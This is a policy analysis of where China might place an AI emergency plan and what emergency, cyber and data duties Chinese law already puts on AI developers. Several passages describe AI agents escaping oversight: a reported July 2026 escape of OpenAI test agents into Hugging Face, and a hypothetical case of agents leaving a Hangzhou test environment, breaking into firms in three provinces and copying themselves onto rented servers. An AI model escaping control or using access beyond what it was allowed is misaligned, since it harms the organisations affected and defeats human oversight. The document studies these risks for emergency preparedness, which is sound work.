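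The CAC might prefer not to write a binding plan. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the framework, observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI and had instead exerted its influence through TC260's yearly updates. This approach is quick, as TC260 has issued three versions of the framework in about two years. It suits advice on testing models, but in an emergency people need to know who must do what, and a non-binding framework cannot impose duties on a carrier or a ministry.

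This placement is limiting once harm spreads beyond the network. MIIT cannot use its own plan to assign tasks to the health authorities, who may not have read it. If the State Council General Office forwarded the plan, the health authorities would receive it, but its division of labour would still be incomplete.

### Separate plans for health, finance and transport

The premise behind sector plans is that people in a sector know best what to do when an AI system fails there, and that cyber specialists in Beijing cannot write good instructions for them. A hospital needs instructions for prescribing and monitoring by hand, a bank for halting automatic payments, and a railway for running trains with staff in place of software.

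Sector bodies have already begun work on AI safety. Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 asked regulators to adapt its risk grading to their own fields, based on how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely. In January 2026 TC260 circulated a draft guide to the secure use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则 (2026)*. Its drafters included information centres of the health, education and emergency management ministries, a transport communications centre and two of the largest state banks. Although security guidance is not emergency planning, work on it means that each sector has some people who know both AI and the sector's services.

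But one model can serve all the sectors at once. Suppose a faulty update makes a widely used model unreliable. Hospitals would activate the health plan, banks the finance plan and railways the transport plan, and each regulator would see a separate problem. The regulators would all call the same developer and might ask for different things. The health regulator might want the old version restored immediately, while the finance regulator might want nothing changed until its investigators had copied the evidence.

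Better communication between regulators would reduce this problem but not solve it, since none of them would have the authority to choose between the two requests. Sector plans are therefore a poor substitute for a central plan, though in practice a central plan would need them as a supplement. A special plan that required hospitals to "switch to manual procedures" would be useless unless someone had already written those procedures.

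Sector plans also don't cover emergencies that fall outside every sector. For example, health and finance plans wouldn't cover an AI agent that copies itself between rented servers until it harmed a patient or a bank.

### A catastrophe plan

Article 14 of the Plan Measures lets national departments write catastrophe plans based on a risk assessment for their sector. MEM says these plans are meant for extreme, low-probability, high-risk situations, which is how many researchers describe the worst outcomes of AI. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, define an AI catastrophe as something on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Framework 3.0 lists risks to human survival among those that call for timely measures.

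Not everyone in the Chinese system considers such outcomes urgent. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Catastrophe plans are meant for unlikely events, so low probability is not a good reason to go without one. It is a good reason to plan for likelier emergencies first, if the same officials have to write those plans too.

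A more serious problem is that a department's catastrophe plan under Article 14 coordinates the response only in its own sector or field. A CAC plan of this kind would prepare the CAC and the organisations it supervises for an extreme event, but hospitals, power companies and the police would also have to respond. The State Council could make the plan binding on other departments by approving it and managing it as a special plan, but the plan would then face all the delays of a special plan and still have a narrower range.

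A catastrophe plan could also start too late. An agent that escapes from a test may do nothing remarkable for a day, and an official with a catastrophe plan would have to decide whether the escape was the start of a catastrophe. Under the Overall Plan, authorities should raise the response level decisively for extreme events, but they can do so only if a lower-level response is already under way. So a catastrophe plan works best as the top layer of another plan, with instructions for when ordinary measures have failed, such as which networks to isolate and how to run essential services without them.

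The emergency programme for 2026–2030 includes stronger capacity to handle catastrophes, which etnet's report on the programme (2026) presents as part of work on industrial safety and natural disasters. Teams and supplies meant for a major earthquake would help after an explosion caused by AI, but would be of little use for finding copies of an AI model.

### Which placement fits best

The special plan is the strongest candidate for preparing for a severe AI emergency. It is the only one that can bind all the departments, name a commander for them and cover the harm wherever it spreads. Its disadvantage is delay, which is serious in a field where TC260 has rewritten its framework every year.

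For the next year or two, an annex to the cyber plan looks like the better option. It already has a lead body, it covers the type of event that officials mention most often, and it could later become a chapter of a special plan. The risk is political, because once the annex existed, a ministry that didn't want new duties could say that AI already had a plan, and the harder questions about hospitals and factories might go unanswered for years.

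The weakest alternative is to write no plan and rely on the leadership to create a national command body in an emergency. The leadership could probably assemble a capable group within a day or so, but its members would start without agreed criteria, a list of contacts at the developers, or any practice working together.

### A worked case: test agents in three provinces

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Standard.

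In a similar hypothetical event in China, a developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, is testing a group of agents. One night they leave the test environment and enter the systems of a logistics company in Jiangsu, a software company in Guangdong and a hospital group in Sichuan. They also start copies of themselves on rented servers in Guangdong. For six hours they copy files and nothing stops working, but then the hospital group loses access to its patient records.

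Under the present rules, each company has to contain the damage and report to its local authorities. Officials in Jiangsu, Guangdong and Sichuan would each see what looks like an ordinary break-in. When an emergency crosses regional borders, the Overall Plan has the regions respond jointly or their common superior take command, which for three provinces is the central leadership. But officials can't apply that rule until someone has connected the three break-ins. The developer could connect them at once from its own records, if it noticed the escape and reported it. Otherwise, investigators in different provinces would have to compare their findings.

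The next table shows how three of the placements would change this, assuming that a special plan counts loss of control as an emergency even before there is damage, an annex keeps the cyber plan's current definition of an incident, and MIIT writes a departmental plan.

| | Special plan | Annex to the cyber plan | MIIT departmental plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who activates it, and when | The national command body, on the CAC's advice, soon after the developer's report | The CAC, perhaps only when the hospital loses its records | MIIT, for the companies in its field |
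| Who commands | The leader whom the plan names | An emergency headquarters, with the CAC coordinating | MIIT in its own field; health authorities and police in theirs |
| Who can order a shutdown | The command body, in all the provinces | Zhejiang's government at the CAC's request, or a command body of the State Council | Zhejiang's government at MIIT's request, or MIIT where other rules give it the power |

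Under the special plan, the developer's report would reach the CAC through the authorities in Zhejiang. The CAC would compare it with reports from other provinces and propose a response level. The health authorities would be involved from the start, so the hospital group could receive a warning some hours before its records disappeared. But if the drafters worded the trigger to require proof of serious harm, the special plan would begin no earlier than the annex.

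The annex is slower in this version of the case because the cyber plan requires both harm to networks, systems or data and a negative effect on society. The CAC could argue that copying files harms data, but in the first six hours it would struggle to show any effect on society. Adding a sentence to the annex that makes an uncontrolled agent an incident in itself would remove most of the delay. After the hospital failed, the CAC would coordinate the digital response while the health authorities looked after patients under their own plans, and the two would have to arrange how to work together during the night.

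MIIT could act quickly on part of the problem. Its local regulators would contact the developer and the software company, and it could ask carriers and cloud companies to find and cut off the copies in Guangdong. Its plan would not cover the hospital group. If MIIT wanted to keep a server running to trace the agents and the hospital wanted it shut off immediately, neither would have the authority to decide. The central leadership could appoint a command body to settle the matter, but it would be improvising an arrangement that a special plan already contains.

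None of the plans would create a power to shut anything down. The Overall Plan allows business and production to be suspended in response to warnings only "according to law" (依法), and a lower plan cannot go further. The most likely legal basis is Article 73 of the Emergency Response Law, on banning the use of equipment, but a province's authority to use it depends on where the machines are. Sichuan can order its hospital group to disconnect a server, but its authority over a developer in Hangzhou is doubtful. A command body set up by the State Council does not have this problem, because under Article 20 its orders have the same force as the State Council's own.

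An emergency headquarters under the annex would have less certain powers if a Party office convened it, because Article 20 refers to command bodies that governments create. A Chinese developer would probably obey the CAC anyway, but a cloud company that had to cut off paying customers along with the agents might first ask for a written order from a body with clear legal authority. The CAC's rules on generative AI might not provide that authority, because Zhang and colleagues describe them as regulating services open to the public, and these agents were still in testing.

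The choice of plan would also affect when the emergency ends. Under the Overall Plan, whoever starts a response declares it over. With a departmental plan and separate local responses, Sichuan could end its response once the hospital had its records back, while a copy of the agents was still running on a server in Guangdong. Under a special plan, the command body would decide when to end the response for all the provinces, and the drafters could require that body to account for every known copy first.

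## What provinces and cities could plan for themselves

In the Hangzhou case, officials in four provinces would each be dealing with part of the emergency before any national body took over. A province or city could prepare for this by writing its own AI special plan, and the local rules considered here do not require it to wait for a national one. Officials could use the plan to organise the response on their own territory, but not to give orders elsewhere.

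### What each level plans

Provincial plans organise the province's response, and city and county plans organise the local response. Under Shaanxi's 2024 rules on managing emergency plans (*陕西省突发事件应急预案管理办法*), a provincial plan also sets out the duties of city and county governments. A city or county plan covers controlling hazards, reporting, first rescue efforts and securing the site. Drafters who want to give a task to a neighbouring government must first agree this with that government.

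A provincial AI plan might specify which office compares reports from different cities and when to send experts. A city plan would name the official who phones the developer at night, the data centre staff who can disconnect a server, and the hospital wards that must be ready to go back to paper records.

Shanghai, Beijing and Chongqing are cities with the rank of a province, so their districts do much of the concrete planning. The government of Minhang District in Shanghai reports that the district has one overall plan, 38 special plans and 14 plans for its towns and subdistricts (闵行区人民政府, 2026).

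Minhang District's draft overall plan, released for comment in August 2026 as *闵行区突发事件总体应急预案（征求意见稿）*, shows how a hazard without a lead department can be left out. Its table assigns lead bodies to 35 types of emergency, from earthquakes and gas accidents to food poisoning and large power cuts, but doesn't include AI or cybersecurity. Unlike the national Overall Plan, the draft doesn't mention AI safety in its monitoring section. It mentions AI only as a technology for officials to use.

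The table may be incomplete. Minhang has six special headquarters, but the draft lists only four, and one of the other two could handle cyber incidents. Many AI failures would also fit an existing row because of the harm they cause. For example, if a faulty AI system stopped the metro, the district transport commission would lead.

An incident that fitted no row would be harder to handle because it would have no lead department. In Minhang, the lead department decides whether to start a response at the two lower levels, III and IV. It proposes level I and II responses to the district's leaders, who can also start them on their own initiative. Without a lead department, an AI incident might have to look serious enough to involve those leaders before anyone had clear authority to start a response.

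### Approval and filing

A local special plan goes through much the same steps as a national one, at a lower level. In Shaanxi, the drafters hold an expert review, normally with an odd number of reviewers and at least five. The emergency management department then checks the procedure, the format and whether the draft fits the overall plan. The draft and the department's opinion go to the government at the same level for approval. The government's general office or a command body then issues the plan.

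Shanghai's 2024 draft rules (*上海市突发事件应急预案管理实施办法(征求意见稿)*) also allow a coordinating body to issue a special plan. That could suit AI, because the office of the city Party committee's cyberspace commission already organises the response to cyber incidents.

The type of emergency can change who approves a plan. Under the 2025 draft rules for Beijing's Chaoyang District, *北京市朝阳区突发事件应急预案管理办法（征求意见稿）*, plans for disasters, accidents and health emergencies go to the district government for approval, while plans for social safety incidents go to a body under the district Party committee. An AI plan about software failures would presumably go to the district government, since the Overall Plan classes digital incidents as accidents. A plan about AI-generated rumours that set off unrest might go to the Party body.

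Departmental plans can also face more checks locally than nationally. Under Shanghai's draft rules, the emergency management department coordinates these plans before the drafting department approves them. Minhang's draft plan also requires the district government's approval. A local cyberspace office that chose a departmental plan for speed might therefore save less time than the CAC would.

Plans are filed within 20 working days of being issued. Shaanxi files a special plan with the local emergency management department and with the lead department one level up. A provincial AI plan would therefore go to a central lead department, most likely the CAC, but only after it was in force.

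### Whether a city could go first

The rules Gansu adopted in July, *甘肃省突发事件应急预案管理实施办法* (2025), contain the clearest procedure for adding a plan. A body that wants to add or drop a special plan must apply for approval from the government at its own level. Governments can also order special plans that are not in their drafting programme. Shanghai and Chaoyang use different procedures.

| | Gansu, rules in force | Shanghai, 2024 draft | Chaoyang District, 2025 draft |
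|---|---|---|---|
| How a new special plan gets onto the list | The drafting body applies to the government at its own level | The emergency management department puts it in a programme that the government approves | The drafting body needs approval to list it as a district special plan |
| Plans outside the programme | The government can order them | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Who approves the finished text | The government at the same level | The government at the same level | The district government, or a Party body for social safety plans |

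None of the three requires a national plan on the same subject to exist first. Reviewers check that a draft follows higher plans, but they could compare an AI plan only with the Overall Plan and perhaps the cyber plan. Hangzhou would follow Zhejiang's rules, which could be stricter. But Article 25 of the Plan Measures leaves approval of local special plans to local governments, so a province that required national consent would be adding its own condition.

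A city would still have to choose a lead department, because that department does the drafting. In its work priorities for 2025, Shanghai's Emergency Management Bureau has a rule of thumb that new industries are led by the body in charge of the field, the one most involved, or the one closest to it. In its priorities for 2026, the bureau called for deciding promptly who supervises new kinds of business and new risks. Both documents concern workplace safety. For AI, the rule could point to several departments, such as the cyberspace office for a public chatbot and the transport commission for a driverless bus. The mayor or the city Party committee could settle the matter much faster than several ministries could.

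Shanghai has promised emergency plans for "emerging fields such as low-altitude aviation" (drones and other low-flying aircraft) in *上海市韧性安全城市建设“十五五”规划* (2026), its programme for urban safety up to 2030. The promise does not depend on a national plan, and its wording could cover AI. The programme doesn't propose an emergency plan for AI, though it discusses AI at length as a tool for forecasting storms, spotting fire risks, analysing accidents and tracing infections.

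The best argument for a city writing its plan before a national one exists is that it can test the plan on a small scale. Officials in Hangzhou could hold an exercise with a few developers and hospitals, find out which telephone numbers were wrong, and give national drafters a plan that people had already used. The main drawback is that a later national plan could force the city to redo its command structure or grading criteria and seek approval again.

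Economic competition might also discourage a city from acting alone. A draft AI programme from Chongqing's Development and Reform Commission, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）（征求意见稿）*, proposed raising the number of AI companies in the city from 89 in 2025 to 200 by 2030. Officials with such a target may not want to be the first to require developers to take part in emergency exercises, although a company that sells to hospitals might welcome a clear plan.

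### Shanghai's 2026 revision schedule

Shanghai's current round of revisions shows how closely local plans follow national ones. In its notice of 9 March 2026, the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau set different tasks for each level:

- Lead departments had until 31 March to assess every city special plan more than two years old. In principle, they have until the end of the year to revise plans that need it or have changed lead department.
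- By the end of December, districts must revise and issue their overall plans. They must also assess and revise their special plans, for which the notice gives no separate deadline.
- Towns and subdistricts prepare for their own revisions by assessing their plans and risks and surveying their resources.

Departments start work without waiting for the central government. If the CAC revised the national cyber plan to cover AI, the Shanghai department responsible for the city's cyber plan would have to schedule a revision or adjust the one already scheduled. Without a national change, the department could still revise its plan, but it would have no particular reason under the notice to address AI.

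Local departments can also draft their plans while the national ones are still being drafted. When Shanghai's environment bureau replaced the city's 2016 plan for environmental emergencies, it worked from a national plan and a city overall plan that were both still out for comment, according to its drafting note. A city could do the same with a draft national AI plan and have its own version ready soon after the national text came out.

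Revisions to the national plan take time to reach the districts. The national Overall Plan came out in February 2025, and Shanghai issued its own later that year. Minhang District's version was still a draft in August 2026, 18 months after the national plan, even though the plan is general and covers mostly familiar hazards. At the same pace, a national AI plan issued in 2027 might not reach every district until late 2028.

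Local rules can shorten other parts of the cycle. Shanghai's 2024 draft requires exercises and assessments of special plans every two years, rather than every three as in the national rules. The city issued the final version in 2025, according to Minhang's rules of September 2025, and it may differ from the draft. The two-year threshold in the March 2026 notice suggests that the final version kept at least the shorter assessment cycle. Gansu requires drafters to reply to anyone who suggests a revision, so a developer there that warned about a new capability should at least get an answer.

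### Local AI plans so far

A brief search on 4 December 2026 found no AI emergency plan issued by a province, city or district. It did not cover local AI exercises or the overall emergency plans of Beijing, Zhejiang and Guangdong, and it found no public text of Shanghai's 2025 overall plan. The result is therefore weak evidence that local governments have not prepared for AI emergencies. A local cyber plan could contain a paragraph on AI, or a city could have held an exercise without publicising it.

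Chongqing has come closest to proposing emergency measures for AI, in a draft industrial policy from its Development and Reform Commission. The draft includes an AI safety "circuit breaker" (熔断) and "one-click control". It also proposes exploring limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, with compulsory stop switches and logs that people can interpret.

These measures could be very useful in an emergency, but the draft is a programme of things to build by 2030. It does not define the circuit breaker, which appears right after a passage on filtering content in real time, so the device might be meant to stop harmful posts rather than an escaped agent. The draft also does not specify who may use one-click control, what evidence they need, or who must warn the hospitals that depend on the system. An emergency plan would have to answer those questions.

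Chongqing's city government (重庆市人民政府) issued the final programme, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, on 31 July 2026. It aims to have a system of AI safety governance and regulation basically in place by 2030. Even if the final text keeps the circuit breaker, Chongqing would need a separate plan to put someone in charge of it.

### Plans for zones, regions and catastrophes

A city could write an AI plan for one area instead of its whole territory. Shanghai's draft rules allow for a plan covering an "emergency management unit" (应急管理单元), an area where several organisations need a common response. The lead organisation drafts the plan, which covers command, reporting, resources and cooperation with the local government. A district with many AI companies and data centres in one park could use such a plan. Gansu also has industrial parks and development zones write plans, which their own management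 bodies approve. A plan for a park would be easy to rehearse because most participants would work near one another, but it would cover little of the harm outside the park.

In Shaanxi, neighbouring or "related" cities and counties can write joint plans for emergencies that affect a region or river basin. Each plan sets out how they will share information and resources, connect their command systems and coordinate their measures. The governments involved agree on who approves it. Shanghai's draft gives joint plans a wider scope, including the protection of important sites. Shanghai's urban safety programme also calls for better joint plans with its Yangtze Delta neighbours, including Zhejiang and Jiangsu.

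The word "related" matters for AI because the places involved may be far apart. Chongqing, for example, is developing a project to use computing power from Xinjiang, in China's far west, and the draft AI programme calls for security monitoring of the connection. If an agent run by a Chongqing company began copying itself in a Xinjiang data centre, Chongqing could not use its own plan to direct the staff there. In a joint plan, the two governments could name contacts, adopt a common report format and agree to preserve the logs before shutting anything down. Neither government could use the plan to command the other, and it would help only in places that had signed it.

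Very large cities can also write a catastrophe plan, which officials in Shaanxi manage as a special plan. Shaanxi's provincial departments are to follow the catastrophe plans of the national departments above them, so a very large city has more freedom than a provincial department to write a plan before the national departments do.

A city's catastrophe plan would be most useful if it dealt with consequences, whatever the cause. Under Shanghai's draft rules, drafters should consider extreme situations such as widespread loss of roads, networks and power. A plan for running hospitals, water and emergency calls for three days without a network would work whether the cause was an AI system, an ordinary cyberattack or a typhoon. It would also avoid the argument over whether AI should have its own plan. But it would not stop the AI system, so the city would still need instructions for the developer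 and the data centres.

### What a local plan could not settle

A city cannot assign duties to the CAC, MIIT or another province. Its plan can specify when local officials should ask for help and what information they should send, but the central body decides how to respond.

Cities also cannot set the official criteria for grading an AI emergency, but this need not stop them from planning a response. Shanghai's draft lets those writing a plan decide whether to divide the response into levels and what each level involves. A city could start its highest-level response whenever an agent escaped a developer's control, even if nobody had yet decided whether the event was "major" under the national criteria.

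A local shutdown can also harm people elsewhere. Suppose Hangzhou orders a developer to switch off a faulty model under a city plan, and hospitals in Lanzhou are using the same model to check doses. Switching it off without warning might endanger patients there, even if leaving it on might endanger patients in Hangzhou. The city's plan could require the developer to keep a list of critical customers and warn them first. But if Gansu's health officials asked for two more hours and Hangzhou refused, neither local plan could settle the dispute, and the central government would have to decide.

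## What emergency planning AI developers already owe

If a city wrote an AI plan, the companies it called on would already have emergency duties under national law. Legislators and ministries designed most of these duties for accidents, networks and data. The duties bind AI developers because developers employ people, run servers and hold data. TC260's response guide does deal with incidents at AI services, but companies don't have to follow it.

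### Company plans under the Plan Measures

Under Article 16 of the Plan Measures, a company's plan should focus on who is responsible for the response, hazard monitoring, the main tasks, reporting, warnings and the start of a response, the measures to take, evacuation, and calling up resources. An AI developer could fill in some of these items easily. The responsible person might be an engineer with authority to take a model offline at any hour, and the resources might include backup servers and a cloud supplier's night staff. Other items apply only to some emergencies. Evacuation, for example, matters in a data centre fire but not when a model recommends the wrong drug dose.

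Article 16 also lets large groups build a system of plans, and lets businesses with a single, minor hazard shorten theirs. The Measures contain no method for judging the danger of software, so a start-up with ten employees could claim the shorter form even if a thousand clinics relied on its model.

The Measures govern how companies write and maintain plans, but they don't require every company to have one, and they set no fines. Any such requirement or fine has to come from other laws.

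Under Article 25, the head of the company approves the plan by signing it, and the company issues it in its own name. Local governments and sector regulators can add steps. In Yunnan, for example, the 2024 rules issued by the commission that oversees provincial state-owned companies, *省属企业突发事件应急管理办法*, require the board to approve the plan and the company to send the commission a copy. A signature makes it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance later, but nobody outside the company has to check whether the plan would work.

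Filing requirements depend on who owns the company. Article 26 requires large groups owned by the central government (中央企业) to file their overall plans with MEM and their plans for particular emergencies with the national lead department. Their subsidiaries file with local authorities. The article does not mention private companies, which develop many of China's best-known models. A state-owned telecoms carrier that wrote a plan for AI emergencies would have to file it, but would first need to work out which department leads on AI. Moonshot, the private developer of Kimi K3, would have to file only if a local or sector rule required it. Officials might therefore contact a developer during an emergency without having seen its plan.

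Under Article 28, a company has 20 working days after issuing a plan to disclose it to its staff and to other organisations and areas that an emergency might affect. These are mostly neighbours in the case of a chemical plant, but an AI developer might have to include hospitals a thousand kilometres away. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who would be affected. Disclosure could also help an attacker, for example by revealing how long the company takes to notice an intrusion. A developer could probably limit disclosure to an abridged version, as Article 23 allows, although that article mainly describes plans that go to an outside body for approval.

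### Exercises and the question of data centres

Article 32 requires any organisation that writes a plan to set up a system of exercises. It also requires special and departmental plans to be exercised at least once every three years. That minimum does not apply to a private developer's plan, so the developer must exercise its plan but can choose how often.

AI developers are not on the article's list of organisations, such as mines and hospitals, that must hold exercises aimed at their own hazards. The closest entry is "important infrastructure" (重要基础设施), listed alongside city water, power, gas, oil and heating suppliers. The Measures do not define this term.

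Large data centres could reasonably be included. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025, refers to computing power as infrastructure that the state wants to build, and a data centre that runs hospital records or bank payments is about as necessary to a city as a pumping station. But Article 20 does not call computing power "important", and many data centres could stop for a day without the public noticing. Centres that only train new models are the weakest candidates because nobody depends on them for a service. Data centres should be judged by what would stop working if they failed, which would put only some of them on the list.

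Even a favourable answer would do little to prepare anyone for a dangerous model. The duty falls on the infrastructure's operator, which may be a cloud company renting servers to the developer. The obvious emergencies for a data centre to rehearse are a power cut, a fire or a cooling failure. Its staff could pass such an exercise without learning how to find an AI agent that had copied itself onto their machines.

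In Yunnan, provincial state-owned companies that run important infrastructure must hold an exercise at least every six months. Other provincial state-owned companies need only hold one a year that is entirely or largely about emergencies.

### Duties on every company under the Emergency Response Law

The Emergency Response Law adds duties that apply in every industry. Under Article 35, every organisation must regularly identify and assess its hazards, take precautions, and report to the local government or the relevant department on emergencies that might occur there. Article 39 requires organisations to form a full-time or part-time emergency rescue team from their own employees. Software companies are not exempt from these provisions, although the provisions are better suited to businesses such as warehouses.

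Under Article 42, companies must hold "necessary" emergency drills for their staff as the local government requires, taking account of their own circumstances. A city such as Hangzhou could cite this article to ask its AI developers to practise shutting down a model, without waiting for an AI plan or a new law. A developer might object that the article is meant for fire drills and first aid, since it mentions drills together with teaching people about emergencies, but the wording is broad enough for the city's reading.

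Article 60 applies earlier, requiring anyone who discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may be coming, to report immediately to the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist body. This could cover a developer that finds its agents have left their test environment but have not yet damaged anything, though the developer would first have to recognise that serious social harm was possible. Article 96, which lists the law's fines for companies, includes none for failing to report under Article 60. A company can be fined under Article 96 if it found a hazard, failed to remove it in time and so caused an emergency above the lowest grade.

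When an accident happens at a company, Article 78 requires the company to control the source of danger, prevent the harm from spreading and report to the county government. The Overall Plan classifies cybersecurity incidents as accidents, so a developer with a severe enough cyber incident would seem to have the same duties. None of these articles requires an AI developer to write an emergency plan, a duty that Articles 36 and 37 impose on hazardous industries and the operators of crowded places.

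### The duty to have a cyber plan

The Cybersecurity Law imposes the clearest planning duty on AI developers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the law's current numbering. Article 27 requires every network operator to write an emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents. When an incident occurs, the operator must immediately activate the plan, take remedial measures and report.

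This was Article 25 before the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, and older documents use that number. One is *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), in which the CAC answered questions about its rules on reporting incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

In China Law Library's English version of the reporting rules, "network operator" covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. A developer that trains models on its own connected servers would therefore need a plan before it released anything. The Cybersecurity Law thus goes further than the CAC's rules on generative AI, which concern services open to the public.

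What the plan must cover is less clear. Article 27 mentions system vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks and intrusions. The CAC's definition of a reportable incident is broader. It is close to the one in the national cyber plan but also covers harm to "business applications". If a faulty model gave a hospital's booking system the wrong instructions and patients missed operations, the developer would have good reason to treat this as an incident, but might not recognise it as one if its plan dealt only with hacking.

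Article 27 does not mention exercises. Article 36 requires a plan and regular drills, but only from operators of critical information infrastructure. Under Article 33, this infrastructure includes systems in telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, finance and other important fields whose damage, failure or loss of data could severely endanger national security or the public interest. The State Council determines the exact scope. A bank that uses an AI model may well be such an operator even if the model's developer is not.

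This test includes loss of data, so a developer might meet it if its stolen model could help people attack power grids, even if no public service depended on its servers. Article 33 also encourages other network operators to join the protection scheme voluntarily. Under Article 41, the CAC coordinates regular drills for operators in the scheme, so a leading developer that joined would practise with the authorities it might need to contact in an emergency.

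The penalties rise steeply once harm has occurred. The table shows the fines in Article 61 for companies that neglect these duties.

| Situation | Fine on the company |
|---|---|
| An ordinary network operator has no plan | A warning, and possibly 10,000–50,000 yuan |
| It refuses to correct this, or harm to cybersecurity follows | 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| A critical infrastructure operator has no plan or holds no drills | A warning, and possibly 50,000–100,000 yuan |
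| It refuses to correct this, or harm to cybersecurity follows | 100,000–1 million yuan |
| Either kind of operator causes severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million yuan |
| Either kind causes exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2–10 million yuan |

Fang Yu notes in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the 2025 amendments raised the maximum fine for critical infrastructure operators from one million yuan to ten million. In the worst cases, the people directly responsible can also be fined up to one million yuan each. But an ordinary developer with no plan risks at most 50,000 yuan (about 7,400 US dollars) if it then corrects the fault and nothing goes wrong. A company that copied a template from the internet would probably avoid even that fine, because Article 61 sets no quality standard for the plan.

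Reporting deadlines are stricter. Li Jun, Huang Ying and Zhao Siyun of the law firm Han Kun explain in *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* that companies have four hours to first report an incident graded "larger" or worse, and can have only one hour in closely regulated sectors such as finance. If the incident involves a crime such as hacking, the company must also report it to the police within 24 hours. Companies must report flaws in network products to MIIT's vulnerability platform within two days. A developer's plan needs to settle in advance who reports what to which authority, since four hours is little time to work that out.

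The article on AI that legislators added to the law creates no new binding obligations for developers, as AI Safety in China notes.

### Data rules and generative AI rules

The State Council issued the Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*) in September 2024, and they have been in force since 1 January 2025. Article 11 requires companies that handle network data to have an emergency plan for data incidents and to activate it immediately when one occurs. Article 30 also requires the data security offices of holders of "important data" to organise regular emergency exercises. Whether a developer's training data or model weights count as important data depends on how regulators classify them.

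MIIT's data plan fills the gap for many developers. It requires companies that handle data in the ministry's field to hold exercises, even if none of their data is "important". This is probably the most specific exercise duty that now applies to an ordinary AI developer. But it covers only data incidents, so a company can meet it by rehearsing only leaks of customer records.

The rules written for AI services contain less about planning. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and other departments issued in 2023, do not expressly require an emergency plan. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report. Two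 earlier sets of CAC rules, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic text, images and sound, require providers to have a management system for handling emergencies but leave its contents to the provider.

Chinese law requires an AI developer to plan for intrusions and data leaks and to respond to illegal content. None of these rules requires the developer to decide who may shut down a model that is harming people.

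### How hazardous industries compare

Workplace safety law is much more demanding. Article 36 of the Emergency Response Law requires mines, smelters, builders and companies that handle dangerous materials to write specific emergency plans, keep rescue equipment and supplies, and search their premises for hazards. MEM's 2019 rules on plans for workplace accidents (生产安全事故应急预案管理办法) set out the details.

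| | Hazardous companies, under the workplace-safety rules | Ordinary AI developers, under the cyber and data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of plan | A comprehensive plan, special plans and on-site response plans, simplified for small or low-risk firms | A plan for cyber incidents and one for data incidents |
| Filing | With the emergency management authorities or the safety regulator, within 20 working days | No general duty |
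| Exercises | At least every six months, with a report to the safety regulator | Required for data incidents in MIIT's field; otherwise no fixed interval |

In these rules, a "special plan" (专项应急预案) is a company's plan for one kind of accident, such as a gas leak. The comprehensive plan covers the whole company, and an on-site plan covers a particular place or machine. Special plans approved by the State Council have the same Chinese name, but a company's special plan is not binding on a ministry. The meaning of "a special plan for AI" therefore depends on who issued it.

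The Work Safety Law also applies to AI developers, because it requires every business to have an accident plan and exercise it. This duty concerns accidents such as an electrical fire in the server room. The Cybersecurity Law connects cyber incidents to workplace safety only after an accident has happened. Under Article 59, if a cyber incident causes a workplace accident, the authorities handle the accident under the laws on work safety and emergencies. If an AI system made a factory's robots injure workers, safety inspectors would therefore get involved, but they would deal mainly with the factory, which has the accident plan and the injured workers.

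Hazardous industries face these stricter rules partly because the authorities know a great deal about how they fail. An inspector can count the gas detectors in a mine and ask when the miners last practised evacuating, but there is no comparable checklist for a model that behaves unpredictably. The lack of a checklist doesn't explain why private developers need not file a plan or report on exercises, since neither requires special knowledge of AI. More likely, the lawmakers were thinking of deaths in mines and factories, and AI has no similar record.

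### What the TC260 response guide covers

TC260's response guide is an attempt to adapt ordinary incident management to AI services. The committee took comments on the draft from 18 to 31 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). It adopted the final version on 15 September 2025 and released it a week later. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) reports that the guide is meant to help carry out the 2023 generative AI rules and addresses both service providers and the departments that respond to incidents.

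MLex reports that the guide has ten categories of incident. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) adds that they follow section 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. That standard also has ten categories, so the two lists are very probably the same. In the table, the examples for data, content and cyberattacks come from AI Safety in China's account of the guide, and the other examples are illustrations.

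| Category | Example at an AI service |
|---|---|
| Malicious programs | A virus on the servers that run the model |
| Cyberattacks | Someone tampers with the model or floods the service with requests |
| Data security | A leak, or the poisoning of training data with false material |
| Information content | The model produces illegal content or shares hacking techniques |
| Equipment and facility failures | A power fault stops the servers |
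| Improper operation | An employee gives an AI agent access it should not have |
| Security weaknesses | The company finds an unrepaired flaw in its software |
| Abnormal behaviour | Unusual logins or network traffic |
| Force majeure | A flood reaches the data centre |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above |

The content category is broader than its name suggests. By including hacking instructions, TC260 treated dangerous knowledge as harmful content even when only one user sees it. A provider could apply the same reasoning to instructions for a biological weapon, which makes it a little easier to fit such a case into the existing digital rules. The guide itself does not extend the category that far.

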